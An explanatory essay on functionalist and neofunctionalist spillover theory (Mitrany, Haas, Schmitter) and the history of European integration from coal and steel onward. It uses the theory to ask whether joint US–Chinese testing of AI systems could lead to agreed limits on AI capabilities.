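# Functionalist Spillover Theory and Whether Technical Cooperation Leads to Political Restraint

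## The theory that technical cooperation spreads into politics

Functionalism and neofunctionalism are theories of international relations which predict that cooperation between states on a technical task will tend to grow. A joint task that goes well gives the participants reasons to take on related tasks, and in time they make joint decisions on matters that governments regard as political. Scholars call this process spillover, in which earlier cooperation leads states to work together on more issues and gives their common institutions more authority.

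Political scientists developed these ideas between the 1940s and the 1960s, mostly with Western Europe in mind, but the same reasoning now applies to artificial intelligence. The United States and China, which are racing each other to build more capable AI systems, could begin testing such systems together, with agreed methods or shared results. Anyone who expects this to make the two governments more likely to accept a later limit, such as a commitment not to train systems beyond a stated level of capability, is relying on some version of spillover.

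### Mitrany's functionalism

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political scientist who worked in London and Princeton, set out the functionalist case in a pamphlet, *A Working Peace System* (1943). The League of Nations had failed, and many of his contemporaries wanted to replace it with a regional or world federation. Mitrany rejected both the League's model and federation, for reasons that Rosenboim (2013) reconstructs in *From the Private to the Public and Back Again*. He argued that a pact that lays down rules for states breaks when a member's immediate interests outweigh its willingness to enforce them. He thought a federation would repeat the faults of the state on a larger scale. A federation of democracies would also depend on a shared idea of democracy, and could break up if one member changed its constitution.

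Mitrany started instead from needs. In his view, people will cooperate where they see a common need that only a joint institution can meet. An agency created to meet that need takes its authority from its function and has none outside it. A transport agency would cover whatever territory the traffic crosses and hold whatever powers the job requires, while a currency exchange agency might have different members and powers. Mitrany expected form to follow function in this way, so he declined to draw up institutional plans in advance. He had spent the 1930s in the United States and admired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public agency that managed a river basin across several states.

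States would survive in this order. Mitrany thought they were too weak to deliver welfare and too strong in warfare and propaganda, and he wanted other institutions to help provide welfare and reduce states' power in the other two areas. He expected the effect on war to be indirect. As people got more of the services they wanted from agencies that ignored borders, they would shift their support to those agencies, and frontiers would lose much of their meaning. Mitrany (1948) did not offer this as a finished doctrine, writing in *The Functional Approach to World Organization*, "I do not represent a theory. I represent an anxiety." His anxiety was that reformers of the international order accepted nothing short of a perfect goal, and so proposed schemes that no actual government could carry out.

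The weakest part of the argument is Mitrany's assumption that the technical problem would dictate an agency's policies and leave its experts with nothing to contest. Several critics find this naive and undemocratic. *International functionalism and democracy*, an article on the dispute, partly defends Mitrany by arguing that he could have dropped the assumption, because agencies that fit their function may be better at meeting some needs even if people argue over what those agencies should do. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, a French rereading of Mitrany, objects that so much faith in common needs ends up implying that experts can resolve political conflicts through debate. That may be nearly true of the spacing of railway tracks, but a disagreement between two rivals over which of them should be stronger is not a technical problem in this sense.

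### What Haas and Lindberg changed

Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, kept Mitrany's interest in practical tasks but rejected the idea that they would run themselves. In *The Uniting of Europe*, Haas (1958) used the European Coal and Steel Community as his test case. Through it, six countries had put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Transformations in World Politics*, describe his theory as a more political version of a technocratic vision. In Haas's account, the process does not require idealism, because groups inside each country compete and collude in pursuit of their own interests, and the officials of the common institution look for a settlement that enough of them can accept.

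Whereas Mitrany had looked to the public, Haas looked to elites, above all the leaders of parties, business associations and trade unions, and assumed that the general public would go along. Leon Lindberg, who published a study of the European Economic Community in 1963, paid more attention to civil servants. Haas and Lindberg also assumed that the staff of a common institution want their own powers to grow, whereas Mitrany gave his agencies no purpose beyond their task. Niemann and Schmitter (2009) note in *Neofunctionalism* that Mitrany set no territorial limit, while the neofunctionalists wrote about regions.

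Haas defined integration as the process by which political actors in several countries shift their "loyalties, expectations and political activities toward a new centre" whose institutions have, or claim, jurisdiction over the existing states. The process ends in a new political community on top of the old ones. Lindberg defined integration as two processes. In the first, nations give up the desire and the ability to conduct foreign and domestic policy independently of each other, and instead decide jointly or delegate decisions to common bodies. In the second, political actors shift their expectations and activities to a new centre. Lindberg's definition leaves out both the shift of loyalties and the end state. Haas soon stopped defining integration by a shift of loyalties and wrote instead about the transfer of authority and legitimacy.

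### Three forms of spillover

Haas and Lindberg described several mechanisms of spillover. Later writers gave each one its own name, and Niemann and Schmitter set out these names. A common market in coal illustrates each mechanism.

Suppose neighbouring countries abolish their tariffs on coal, so that a steelworks can buy from the cheapest mine on either side of a border. The coal still has to travel by rail, and each government sets its own freight rates. A government that wants to protect its mines can charge more to carry foreign coal, which has the same effect as the old tariff. The members can let the coal market fail or agree on common rules for transport. If they agree on rules, they have integrated a second sector to save the first. This is functional spillover, and Haas called the pressure behind it the "expansive logic of sector integration". Integrating transport may then cause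 further problems. The number of possible links also rises faster than the number of sectors: n policy areas form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four areas have six pairs and eight have twenty-eight. Niemann and Schmitter take this point from the political scientist Paul Pierson.

A problem with freight rates changes the law only if people press for a change. Steelmakers who lose money first go to their own ministry, but find that it has no power over rates across the border. They then form an association with steelmakers abroad and complain to the common authority. Trade unions and parties may do the same. Once these groups have gained from a common solution, they expect more from the common authority and press their governments to expand its role. Civil servants can also come to support this, because officials who sit on joint committees for years get used to solving problems together. This pressure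 from elites, inside or outside government, is called political spillover.

Cultivated spillover comes from the officials of the common institution. The staff of the coal authority want the transport rules, partly because their market depends on those rules and partly because the rules would add to their responsibilities. They draft a proposal, seek support from the steelmakers and the national railway officials, and broker a bargain in which a country that concedes on freight rates gains something else, such as aid for its failing mines. Haas described such bargains as "upgrading common interests" and contrasted them with ordinary diplomacy, in which the least willing party sets the terms.

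In 1958 Haas considered spillover more or less automatic and expected a political community in Europe before the end of the twelve-year transition set by the Treaty of Rome. Ruggie and colleagues object that readers mistook the theory for a timetable, and Haas's later work does leave the speed open, but his early forecast did include a deadline, and it failed. Lindberg was already more careful in 1963, when he held that spillover requires the first task to depend on other tasks and governments to want to proceed.

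Niemann and Schmitter add that functional pressure works only on people who find it compelling. When the European Community planned to abolish checks at its internal borders, member governments accepted that they would need common rules on visas and asylum, and they believed this more firmly than the facts about borders warranted. Schmitter, a former student of Haas, also worked out several outcomes other than spillover, including encapsulation, in which cooperation continues its original task without expanding.

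### Hoffmann's objection and Haas's retreat

In 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, withdrew his ministers from the Community's meetings and effectively paralysed it. The next year Hoffmann (1966), in *Obstinate or Obsolete?*, offered a general explanation for such trouble with integration. He argued that in matters of welfare, such as tariffs, which scholars now usually call "low politics", a government will tolerate a loss on one bargain because it expects to gain overall from many. It will not tolerate a loss in "high politics", which covers foreign policy, defence and whatever else it considers vital to the nation, because gains on lesser issues do not make up for it. In high politics, governments prefer an uncertainty they control themselves to one controlled by an untried common institution.

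Hoffmann argued that cooperation stops at a certain line, and that progress in low politics can itself stiffen resistance. The integrationists had hoped to consume sovereignty leaf by leaf, like an artichoke. Hoffmann answered that an artichoke has a heart, and that governments grow more watchful as the leaves come off. A quarrel over foreign policy can also spoil cooperation on welfare that had been going well. Large powers should be harder to satisfy than small ones, because high politics makes up a larger share of their concerns. If that is right, the United States and China are among the least promising pairs for spillover.

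Hoffmann conceded that a state with many economic ties keeps its legal sovereignty but loses some of its freedom to use it: "Gullivers tied are not the same as Gullivers untied". Such ties are a kind of constraint, but they differ from a limit that a government has agreed to, and Hoffmann warned that a Gulliver can wake up and break the ropes.

The setback led Haas to declare his own theory "obsolescent" in print twice during the 1970s. Ruggie and colleagues attribute this simply to de Gaulle. Rosamond (2005), in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*, reads the 1975 essay on obsolescence more as an account of the theory's faults than as a declaration that it was dead. Haas thought the neofunctionalists had not allowed for changes in motive, through which interests that once favoured integration could give way to others that did not.

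Then European integration revived. In the Maastricht Treaty of 1991, the members committed to a common currency, an idea that governments had rejected several times as too great an intrusion on their sovereignty. Ruggie and colleagues count this in Haas's favour, and it shows that the boundary of high politics can move. It is weaker evidence about rivals, because the countries that gave up their currencies were already close partners. In his introduction to the 2004 edition of *The Uniting of Europe*, Haas called the tradition "no longer obsolescent", but he meant versions that others had revised. He had found much less encouragement outside Europe, where most of the international cooperation he examined stayed encapsulated.

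### Epistemic communities

Haas's work on global organisations led him to another way technical work might alter policy, through epistemic communities. These are networks of experts who share causal beliefs and methods and whose advice governments use. John Ruggie introduced the concept to the study of international organisation in 1975, and Haas developed it, adding that the members also share political values. His examples included Keynesian economists and ecologists.

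Cooperation can also spread through expert advice, without economic pressure such as a failing coal market. Experts in several countries agree on what causes a problem and advise their own governments, which then revise their idea of what is in their interest. Haas used the word "learning" only for such a change in causal beliefs and called lesser changes "adaptation". He expected experts to have the most influence on issues that depend heavily on technical information. He and his son Peter Haas also granted that agreed knowledge stays irrelevant until a government acknowledges it, so politicians keep a veto.

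### Lasting, widening and restraining

People who argue that technical cooperation leads to peace often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that cooperation can last. American and Chinese testers of AI systems, for example, might still be meeting after ten years, however relations between their governments had changed. The second is that cooperation can widen, as it would if the same testers added a channel for reporting accidents and then a set of common standards. The third is that cooperation can restrain power, as it would if the two governments accepted a limit on their own capabilities or conduct that they would not have accepted without the earlier work.

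Technical cooperation can last and spread without producing political restraint, but the older definitions of integration make this hard to see. Countries that had completed Lindberg's process would no longer run independent foreign policies, so restraint is part of the end result, and each new joint committee can look like progress towards it. Yet joint tests could continue for decades simply because they demanded little of either side, and they could spread to many subjects while leaving each side's strongest systems unchanged. Two leaders could also agree to a limit directly, without any wider cooperation, and the testers would then deserve credit only if their work had helped to make the agreement possible.

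The claim that matters most for AI is that technical cooperation leads to political restraint, and the theory supports this claim least. Haas thought that international organisations solve problems best when their tasks are specific and separable from national power and status. Such tasks are easy to sustain because they involve little that rivals compete over. Coal and steel were an unusual choice in this respect. Jean Monnet, the French planner behind the Community, picked them partly because any future war would need them, so the common authority had some control over materials needed for war from the start. Joint testing of advanced AI would be somewhat similar, since a thorough test shows each side what the other's systems can do. That brings the two sides closer to a possible limit on those systems, but it also gives both governments a reason to keep their best systems out of the test.

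## When spillover is expected, and the other outcomes

Joint tests of AI systems would give two rival governments some reasons to extend the work and others to restrict it. Haas's early belief that spillover was nearly automatic is little help in judging which reasons would prevail. Philippe Schmitter treated expansion as only one of several possible results, and not a very probable one. He had studied two trade schemes in Latin America, both of which failed, and he thought any theory of integration should also explain disintegration. *A Revised Theory of Regional Integration* (Schmitter, 1970) presented his model, and *Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (Schmitter, 2002) reprinted much of the text with changes prompted by later events in Europe.

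### From tension to decision

Suppose two countries open a joint laboratory to test whether AI models can help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Companies in both countries submit models, staff from both countries run the tests, and either government can block publication of the results.

Schmitter would expect the laboratory to disappoint its founders at some point. The cause may be an outside event. Niemann and Schmitter recall that European cooperation on monetary policy began to develop after President Nixon took the dollar off the gold standard in 1971. Cooperation also creates its own problems, and Schmitter listed four such "contradictions". First, the founders cannot guarantee that both countries will gain equally. If one country's companies submit the stronger models, the other country learns more from the tests. Second, the founders cannot keep the subject separate from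 related ones for long, because a laboratory that stores powerful models must protect them from theft, which brings in computer security. Third, they depend on a wider world they do not control, and a developer in a third country may release a dangerous model that the laboratory has never seen. The last contradiction is envy, because partners who work together learn more about each other's performance and mind it more. This could be acute in an AI race, since the laboratory's scores would replace a vague impression of who is ahead.

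When the results fall short of what the members wanted, they look for other ways to reach the same goal and reconsider how much they are willing to do together. Schmitter called each such round a decision cycle. In the first cycles, called initiation cycles, the joint body has little effect on its members. In the priming cycles, its rules and benefits begin to influence what governments and interest groups want. A few arrangements might then reach a transforming cycle, in which members that have integrated their economies begin to integrate their political systems. Schmitter counted as many as five priming cycles in the European Union's history up to 2002 and doubted that it had reached a transforming cycle.

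Schmitter also named observations that would count against the theory. The basic argument would be false if contradictions appeared and the members neither compensated for them nor looked for alternatives. If an organisation's role changed without any earlier rise in tension, the process he described would not have caused the change. So if two presidents agreed on a capability limit after ten years of untroubled testing and asked the laboratory to check it, this would not be spillover in his sense, no matter how useful the testers had been.

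### Seven outcomes

At each crisis the members can change the scope of their cooperation, which is the range of issues it covers, and its level, which is the authority they give to joint decisions. Either can rise, fall or stay roughly where it was. Schmitter named seven of the nine combinations. For the laboratory, they would look like this:

| Outcome | Scope | Level | The laboratory after a crisis |
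|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Up | Up | It also tests whether models can help with cyberattacks, and it can publish results without the governments' consent. |
| Spill-around | Up | Same | The governments open a separate office for cyberattack tests and keep their vetoes in both places. |
| Build-up | Same | Up | It runs the same tests as before but can delay the release of a model that fails. |
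| Retrench | Down | Up | It gives up chemical weapons but can publish its results on biological weapons freely. |
| Muddle-about | Up | Down | Its staff discuss every kind of AI risk, but both governments must now approve each test. |
| Spillback | Down | Down | It gives up chemical weapons and needs approval for each remaining test, or it closes. |
| Encapsulation | Same | Same | It updates its methods and carries on. |

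Sources disagree about what muddle-about means. *The further development of Neofunctionalism until the early 1970s* (Stumpf 2010), a set of seminar slides that follows the 1971 printing of Schmitter's article, describes it as members letting officials debate more subjects while reducing their power to decide anything. *Spillover in European and South American Integration* (Malamud 2005) also combines wider coverage with less authority. But in 2002 Schmitter used the word for members who try to get by without changing their institutions, which is hard to distinguish from encapsulation. The older meaning describes a forum diplomats will recognise, whose agenda gets longer as its decisions matter less.

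Scope and level are also hard to measure. Schmitter tried to score an organisation's authority with 44 yes-or-no features, and found that the scale could compare institutions roughly but could not follow one institution over time. For scope, Lindberg had proposed a checklist of 22 issue areas. Schmitter preferred to list each country's ministries and agencies by their "political distance" from the original joint work, an idea he took from the political scientist Joseph Nye. In the AI case, a checklist would count cyberattack tests and tests of military systems as one new subject each, although the laboratory could probably add cyberattack tests after some argument but military ones only if two defence ministries gave way.

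Schmitter's two scales also do not measure whether the added authority covers the members' own conduct. Letting a laboratory publish freely on ten subjects would count as full spillover. Giving it the power to delay releases would count only as build-up, since it adds no subjects, but would restrain the two governments more.

### Why most cooperation stays as it is

Schmitter's answer to whether spillover will occur was "it depends!", but he thought the most likely outcome in any given cycle was encapsulation. Under his "hypothesis of natural entropy", governments in a crisis settle on whatever arrangement meets their minimum common aims, then try to seal it off from further disturbance. The people around an organisation also have reasons to keep it as it is. Its clients get a reliable service and do not want to risk it for a larger but less certain gain. Its staff form a small circle attached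 to established procedures, and outsiders get used to the organisation. Schmitter thought that hundreds or thousands of international bodies had ended up this way, and that they did more to reproduce the existing system of states than to transform it. Schmitter and Lefkofridi (2015), in *Neo-Functionalism as a Theory of Disintegration*, still call encapsulation the normal expectation for both regional and global cooperation.

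This seems to conflict with another of Schmitter's claims, that spillover becomes the most likely strategy once the priming cycles are under way. The two claims are compatible only if very few arrangements get that far, which is what he believed. His one clear example is the European Union, and a single success provides little evidence about what caused it. Schmitter also admitted that the model predicts poorly at the start, when chance and local circumstances matter most, and improves only as common institutions gain influence. Any body that the United States and China set up to test AI would begin in this early period, when the theory is least reliable.

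Schmitter did predict that governments are unlikely to press for spillover in that early period, because they feel insecure and mistrust their partners. Leaving is also easier then, since the members have invested less and fewer people depend on the arrangement. If cooperation succeeds, joint decisions become more important and attract more controversy and a wider public. Even welcome changes can provoke a defensive reaction if they come faster than governments can absorb them. Schmitter drew this last point from his work on less developed countries, but it could also apply to AI, where a testing agreement may be out of date within months.

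A government that considers its returns fair, given what it expected and what its partners receive, has no reason to reopen the arrangement and will eventually choose encapsulation. One that thinks its returns are somewhat unfair is likely to ask for more cooperation, either in new areas where it can gain or through a stronger institution that can share out the benefits. If it is too dissatisfied, it retreats instead. For example, if the country with the weaker models thought it was learning little about weapons risks, it might ask the laboratory to share methods for making models safer. If it suspected that the tests were a way to spy on its companies, it would leave, which would end the laboratory because there are only two members.

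Haas and Schmitter made an earlier version of this argument in *Economics and Differential Patterns of Political Integration* (1964). They argued that when some members gain more than others, the imbalance creates an institutional crisis, which may lead the members to expand their common work or to downgrade it. The later version adds that the outcome depends on the degree of dissatisfaction. That is plausible, but Schmitter never said where mild dissatisfaction ends, and without a threshold set in advance, an observer can attribute any expansion to mild dissatisfaction and any exit to severe dissatisfaction. The claim is also uncomfortable for people who want joint testing to grow into a limit on capabilities. If a laboratory satisfied both governments, their satisfaction would probably keep it running but also keep it from growing into such a limit.

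### The background conditions

Since spillover is an exception, the theory must specify where to expect it. Haas and Schmitter listed nine conditions, partly to judge whether a new free trade area in Latin America could lead to political unity. Nye (1965) summarises them in *Patterns and Catalysts in Regional Integration*. Four are background conditions, present before the union begins: the size of the units, the rate of transactions between them, the extent of pluralism, and the complementarity of their elites. Two are the governments' purposes in founding the union and the powers they give it. The last three concern how the union works once it exists: its style of decision-making, the rate of transactions, and the governments' ability to adapt.

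Attempts to apply the theory outside Western Europe showed how many unstated assumptions it relied on. By 2002 Schmitter had added that the European members were all democracies, that none of them expected another member to get its way by force, and that another international organisation looked after their external security. In practice this organisation was NATO, whose strongest member was the United States.

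Nye revised the theory in two ways. In his 1965 article, he looked for catalysts as well as patterns, since favourable conditions may not produce a political union without a further push. Common defence is an obvious candidate, but Nye found that Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania, which already shared a common market, felt no compelling need to federate for it. In *Comparing Common Markets* (1970), he replaced political unity with a more modest outcome, proposing to measure how far countries coordinate twelve economic policies, including scientific and technological research. He also warned that the model was a poor guide when one partner's preferences determine the process.

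The United States and China meet the condition on relative size better than they meet the others. They are the two largest economies, and neither can dictate terms to the other. But Schmitter hypothesizes that members are more likely to think the benefits are fair if their relative size and power stay steady. China has grown much faster than the United States for most of the past forty years, and the gap between them in AI can change within months. A large and generous partner can sometimes make up for inequality. Haas and Schmitter credit much of the success of the Zollverein, the customs union that preceded German unification, to Prussia, which had by far the largest market and sometimes accepted losses to keep its partners content. Neither the United States nor China could treat the other this way.

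Transactions between the United States and China are large but no longer growing as they once did. The two countries still trade hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of goods a year, but each has become less important in the other's trade since the tariffs of 2018. Research papers with authors in both countries multiplied for decades, then became fewer in the early 2020s. Schmitter and Lefkofridi add a stricter requirement, that members should come to depend on each other more than on outsiders. The United States trades more with Mexico and with Canada than with China, and China trades more with Southeast Asia than with the United States.

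Of the four original conditions, the pair falls furthest short on pluralism. Political spillover depends on groups that are free to organise across a border. Haas thought pluralist democracies were open to pressure from such groups because, as Ruggie and colleagues report, he did not believe these societies could consistently assert a single national interest or always attend to foreign dangers. American companies and associations can lobby, sue and join foreign partners with few restrictions. China permits only one trade union federation, led by the Communist Party, and requires foreign non-profit organisations to get official approval to work there. Chinese companies and scientists influence policy, but they cannot join Americans in campaigning against it.

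The same imbalance would affect how pressure reaches national leaders. Malamud suggests that in a region without common bodies such as the European Commission or Parliament, social pressures might all end up with national executives. He points out that integration has been much less successful in South America, where executives ran it from the beginning, than in Europe. The two presidents and their staffs would almost certainly run a US–Chinese arrangement at first.

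Elite complementarity, meaning similar expectations and attitudes among American and Chinese elites, appears stronger among AI researchers than among political leaders. Researchers in both countries read the same papers and use much the same methods, so a group of testers could agree on what a result means. Political leaders in both countries say that AI carries serious risks, but they disagree about how to govern a country, and each side regards a lead in AI as a source of national power. Shared technical judgement may therefore not lead to shared political aims. The two governments better meet another condition, the ability to adapt. Schmitter found that governments in poorer countries had little capacity to absorb the changes that integration brought, whereas the American and Chinese states have large administrations and many technical specialists.

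No outside body provides security for both the United States and China, whose armed forces plan for a war against each other, most obviously over Taiwan. France and West Germany, by contrast, could argue over coal prices while an alliance dealt with their defence. A joint laboratory could offer a narrower kind of security, against terrorists who use AI or systems that escape human control. Schmitter and Lefkofridi regard protection from outsiders as part of the main benefit members expect from integration, so a shared danger of this kind would give the two governments a motive to cooperate, though each would still see the other as a threat.

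### Whether the missing conditions rule spillover out

Schmitter's theory does not apply if one member uses violence to enforce joint decisions or to make others change their strategy. In a note to the 1970 article, he added that violence over unrelated matters does not disprove the theory and may not even make it irrelevant. He had in mind the "Football War" between El Salvador and Honduras, two members of a common market. By this standard, a US–Chinese confrontation over Taiwan would not place a joint AI laboratory outside the theory.

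Fear of force still matters because it makes governments more concerned about unequal gains. Schmitter argued that members of the European Union care less about who gains more because they trust one another not to use force. Without that trust, a small unequal gain can look like a military disadvantage. A dissatisfied government would then ask for more cooperation in only a narrow range of cases, and one bad result might lead it to reject a laboratory it would otherwise have tried to improve.

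How much a missing condition matters also depends on how the conditions combine. Schmitter first guessed that they add up, with each contributing separately to a government's choice. He suspected that this was too simple and that some of them multiply, so that a strong sense of inequality does more harm where few groups organise across borders. For example, a hypothetical pair of countries might score 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 on five conditions, each measured from 0 to 1, while a favourable region scores 0.8 on all five. If the conditions add up, the pair averages 0.38 against the region's 0.8, which is a little under half. If they multiply, the pair's product is 0.0024 against about 0.33, which is less than a hundredth. A strong common interest could therefore make up for weak pluralism if the conditions add up, but hardly anything could if they multiply.

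Schmitter and Lefkofridi say that the theory correctly predicted failure when scholars applied it to less favourable regions outside Europe, which suggests that the conditions matter. But Abdul Aziz Jalloh, who tried the list of conditions on African cases in 1970, concluded that it was irrelevant and incomplete. Schmitter was not persuaded that Africa needed different conditions, though he accepted that the same ones might need different weights there. The failures he knew best also involved poorer countries with weak interest groups and governments that struggled to absorb change. The United States and China have different handicaps, so those failures are only a loose guide to the chances of spillover between them. They justify expecting much less spillover than in Europe, but they do not show that it is impossible.

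A severe shock might still change the odds. An AI accident that harmed both countries could act as a catalyst in Nye's sense, and in Schmitter's model cooperation expands only after some crisis. But a crisis can also push members apart. In *Transcending or Descending?*, written during the euro crisis, Lefkofridi and Schmitter (2014) asked why that crisis might be less benign than the original theory had assumed, even though the EU had met nearly all of the model's conditions for decades. If an AI accident began in one country's laboratories and did most of its damage in the other, the two governments would also have to respond to it while arguing over who was to blame.

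## European integration from coal and steel to defence

Haas developed his theory by studying Western Europe, and the European Union is the one clear example of spillover that Schmitter could name. The process began with France and Germany, which had fought three wars between 1870 and 1945. If joint technical work leads rivals to limit their own power, the evidence should be strongest here. But for political reasons, the first common institution included such limits from the start.

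### What the Coal and Steel Community controlled

After the Second World War the Allies capped German steel production and supervised the country's heavy industry through the International Ruhr Authority. By 1949 the United States planned to restore a German state largely free of such controls. According to Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, this alarmed Germany's neighbours because coal and steel were scarce, and a sovereign Germany could deprive their industries of both or rearm.

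The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, responded on 9 May 1950 by proposing to put all French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority, which other countries could join. According to the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950*, he called this a first step towards a European federation and promised that it would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community in April 1951, and the Community began work in 1952.

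According to CVCE (1997), an archive on European integration, the members of the High Authority swore to defend the general interest of all six countries and did not represent their own. They decided by majority vote and could fine firms, approve or refuse mergers, and prohibit investments that depended on illegal subsidies. Firms had to publish their prices and could not charge some customers more than others. Railways had to charge the same rate for steel whatever the producer's nationality. In a "manifest crisis" the High Authority could set production quotas. The Dutch, however, had insisted on a Council of Ministers to control the High Authority, whose policy measures needed the ministers' assent.

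These powers restrained the members on paper before they had cooperated on anything. West Germany also exchanged limits that applied to it alone for rules that applied to France too. Kriesberg (1960), in *German Businessmen and Union Leaders and the Schuman Plan*, reports interviews from 1956 and 1957 in which businessmen recalled hoping that the Community would end the Ruhr Authority and the occupiers' production limits. The occupiers did drop their quotas when the Community began, though some of the businessmen thought they would have done so anyway.

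### What Haas saw in parties, unions and firms

In the Community's first years, Haas looked for changes in how organised groups behaved. According to a later critic, Moravcsik (2005), in *The European Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy*, Haas's main finding was that industries which had opposed integration came to favour it when they expected a federal authority to solve their common problems more easily.

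Kriesberg's interviews show this change in Germany. The Social Democrats had fought the treaty, partly because it rested on a divided Germany and gave parliaments little influence. Most union leaders belonged to the party and had been cooler towards the plan than businessmen. By 1956 the union leaders had clearly warmed to it, and the party had stopped its hostile criticism. The High Authority had paid for miners' housing, and its studies showed that German workers lived less well than those in most other member countries, which helped the unions in wage bargaining. Union leaders also sat on the Community's Consultative Committee, where they helped shape economic policy at an international level for the first time.

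The businessmen told Kriesberg that they supported the Community, but they complained about its forms and about having a new authority supervising them. Many wanted further steps towards European union without another body as powerful as this one. In both groups, the people most involved in the Community's work liked it best. Self-selection probably explains some of this, but national union leaders were more favourable than local ones, and their unions had not chosen them for their views on Europe.

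This is good evidence for part of political spillover, because participation changed what people wanted from the common institution. It is much weaker evidence that they shifted their loyalties. When Kriesberg asked his respondents to choose between a West Germany united with Western Europe and a neutral, reunified Germany, the union leaders usually chose reunification.

### A Community whose members ignored its rules

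Alter and Steinberg studied the Community's fifty years and concluded that it looked powerful but was mostly ineffective. Even the opening of the common market in 1953 was mainly symbolic, in their view, because no tariffs or quotas protected coal and steel at the time. Coal companies around Aachen, however, told Kriesberg that the end of tariffs had helped them. The French government continued to control steel prices in breach of the treaty, and West Germany was slow to act against cartels. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that firms broke its price rules more often than they kept them. It then allowed prices to differ from the published ones by up to 2.5 per cent. Haas saw this as flexibility, while the economist William Diebold saw an institution that could not enforce its rules. French and Italian steelmakers challenged the concession, and the Community's Court declared it illegal.

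A harder test came in 1959, when Europe had too much coal. The High Authority asked the Council to declare a manifest crisis, but West Germany, France and Italy refused. They wanted each government to manage its own mines.

The Community did eventually limit its members' output. World demand for steel collapsed after 1974, and prices inside the Community fell by 40 per cent in the first year. National subsidies and voluntary quotas failed. In 1981 the governments declared a manifest crisis, and the European Commission, which had taken over the High Authority's powers, imposed compulsory quotas on about 80 per cent of steel products. Alter and Steinberg give several reasons for the change of mind. All the governments now agreed that Europe had to cut steel production permanently, and separate rescues had cost a great deal and achieved little. Ministers could blame officials in Brussels for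 the closures. The treaty was also due to expire in 2002, so any extraordinary powers the governments gave the Commission would be temporary.

Many firms cheated on the quotas, and when steel slumped again in the early 1990s, the governments refused to reimpose them. They let the treaty expire on schedule. The episode is still relevant to restraint because a standing institution was ready to administer a limit once its members wanted one. But a lasting glut persuaded them to want it, after nearly thirty years of joint work had failed to do so.

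### From the Defence Community to the Treaty of Rome

The six countries had meanwhile tried to integrate their armies. When the Korean War began in 1950, the United States pressed for West Germany to rearm, and the French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed that German soldiers serve only in a common European army. The six signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in 1952, but the French parliament rejected it in August 1954, and West Germany rearmed inside NATO instead. Pleven made his proposal before the six signed the coal and steel treaty, so the plan did not result from their work on coal and steel. Its defeat shows only that two years of that work had not overcome French objections to a common army.

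The governments then turned back to the economy. In March 1957 they signed two treaties in Rome, one for a European Economic Community with a common market in nearly all goods and one for a European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. Haas regarded both as spillover from coal and steel. Moravcsik objects that the common market came closer to repudiating the earlier method. Jean Monnet, the planner behind the coal and steel scheme, wanted to integrate one regulated sector after another. He opposed a general customs union, and in 1955 and 1956 he repeatedly begged leading politicians, including the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, to kill the plan.

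The new Community also had weaker powers of enforcement. The High Authority could impose fines and withhold payments, but under the Treaty of Rome the Commission could only take a government to the Court, which could declare that the government had broken its obligations. Alter and Steinberg conclude that the members wanted less supranational authority than before. On Schmitter's two measures, scope rose steeply while the level of authority fell, at least at first, and that combination does not count as spillover. The older Community did supply the text negotiators worked from and a procedure for national courts to refer questions to the common Court. The Court later used that procedure to build up European law, which Moravcsik accepts as a rare area where neofunctionalist claims have held up.

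Euratom stayed closest to Monnet's idea. Nuclear power was new, expensive and technical, and Haas expected cooperation on it to advance. Moravcsik notes that within a few years it was clearly making no progress. (Euratom did begin work in 1958, although Alter and Steinberg list an atomic energy union among the proposals that governments refused.) It still funds research, oversees supplies of nuclear fuel and inspects civil nuclear material to check that nobody diverts it from its declared use. Governments kept their own reactor programmes, and the inspectors' powers do not cover material set aside for defence. France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960, while it was a member. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, but that promise was part of the bargain that took it into NATO. Euratom is therefore a clear case of encapsulation. It has lasted more than sixty years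 and performs a useful check, but the most important limit on a member's weapons came from a separate agreement between governments.

### The empty chair and the single market

In 1965 the Commission tried the kind of bargain that neofunctionalists call cultivated spillover. France wanted secure funding for the common agricultural policy. The Commission's president, Walter Hallstein, offered it in a package that would also give the Community its own revenue and the European Parliament more power. President de Gaulle rejected the package and also objected to the majority voting due to begin in 1966. French ministers boycotted the Council from July 1965 to January 1966. The settlement, known as the Luxembourg compromise, recorded the French view that where very important interests were at stake, members must keep negotiating until they all agreed. For most of the next twenty years, governments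 rarely outvoted one another.

According to Rosamond, Haas replied in 1968 that no "dramatic actor" like de Gaulle had been present when the first Community began, and that his theory had not allowed for one. Niemann and Schmitter add that the Community's tasks and authority still grew in the longer run despite the crisis. They are right, but a theory is hard to refute if it allows twenty years for recovery.

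Integration recovered with the Single European Act of 1986, in which twelve governments committed to a single market by the end of 1992 and accepted majority voting on most of the laws it needed. Large companies had lobbied for it through the European Round Table of Industrialists, since one set of rules would suit them better than twelve. Niemann and Schmitter present this as political spillover at its strongest, but note that growing competition from outside Europe also motivated the companies. Even Moravcsik grants that the Commission under Jacques Delors moved governments further on parts of this programme than they would have gone alone, though he calls this nearly the only proven case of such influence.

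### From free movement to asylum

The single market also led to the clearest example of functional spillover. Its founders wanted people, as well as goods, to cross internal borders without checks. If France stops checking travellers arriving from Germany, anyone whom German officers admit at Frankfurt airport can go on to Paris, so French security depends on German checks. France will then want common standards at the outer border and a common list of the countries whose citizens need visas, because otherwise a traveller could get a visa from the most lenient member and use it to visit the strictest.

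Asylum raises a similar problem. Someone refused asylum in Germany could apply in France, then in Belgium. A more generous neighbour would also undermine a government's strict rules. The members therefore need to decide which country handles each claim, which then gives them a reason to make their asylum rules more alike. According to Niemann and Schmitter, governments also feared that unanimous decisions on migration would become impossible as the Union admitted new members, and this fear helped to bring in majority voting.

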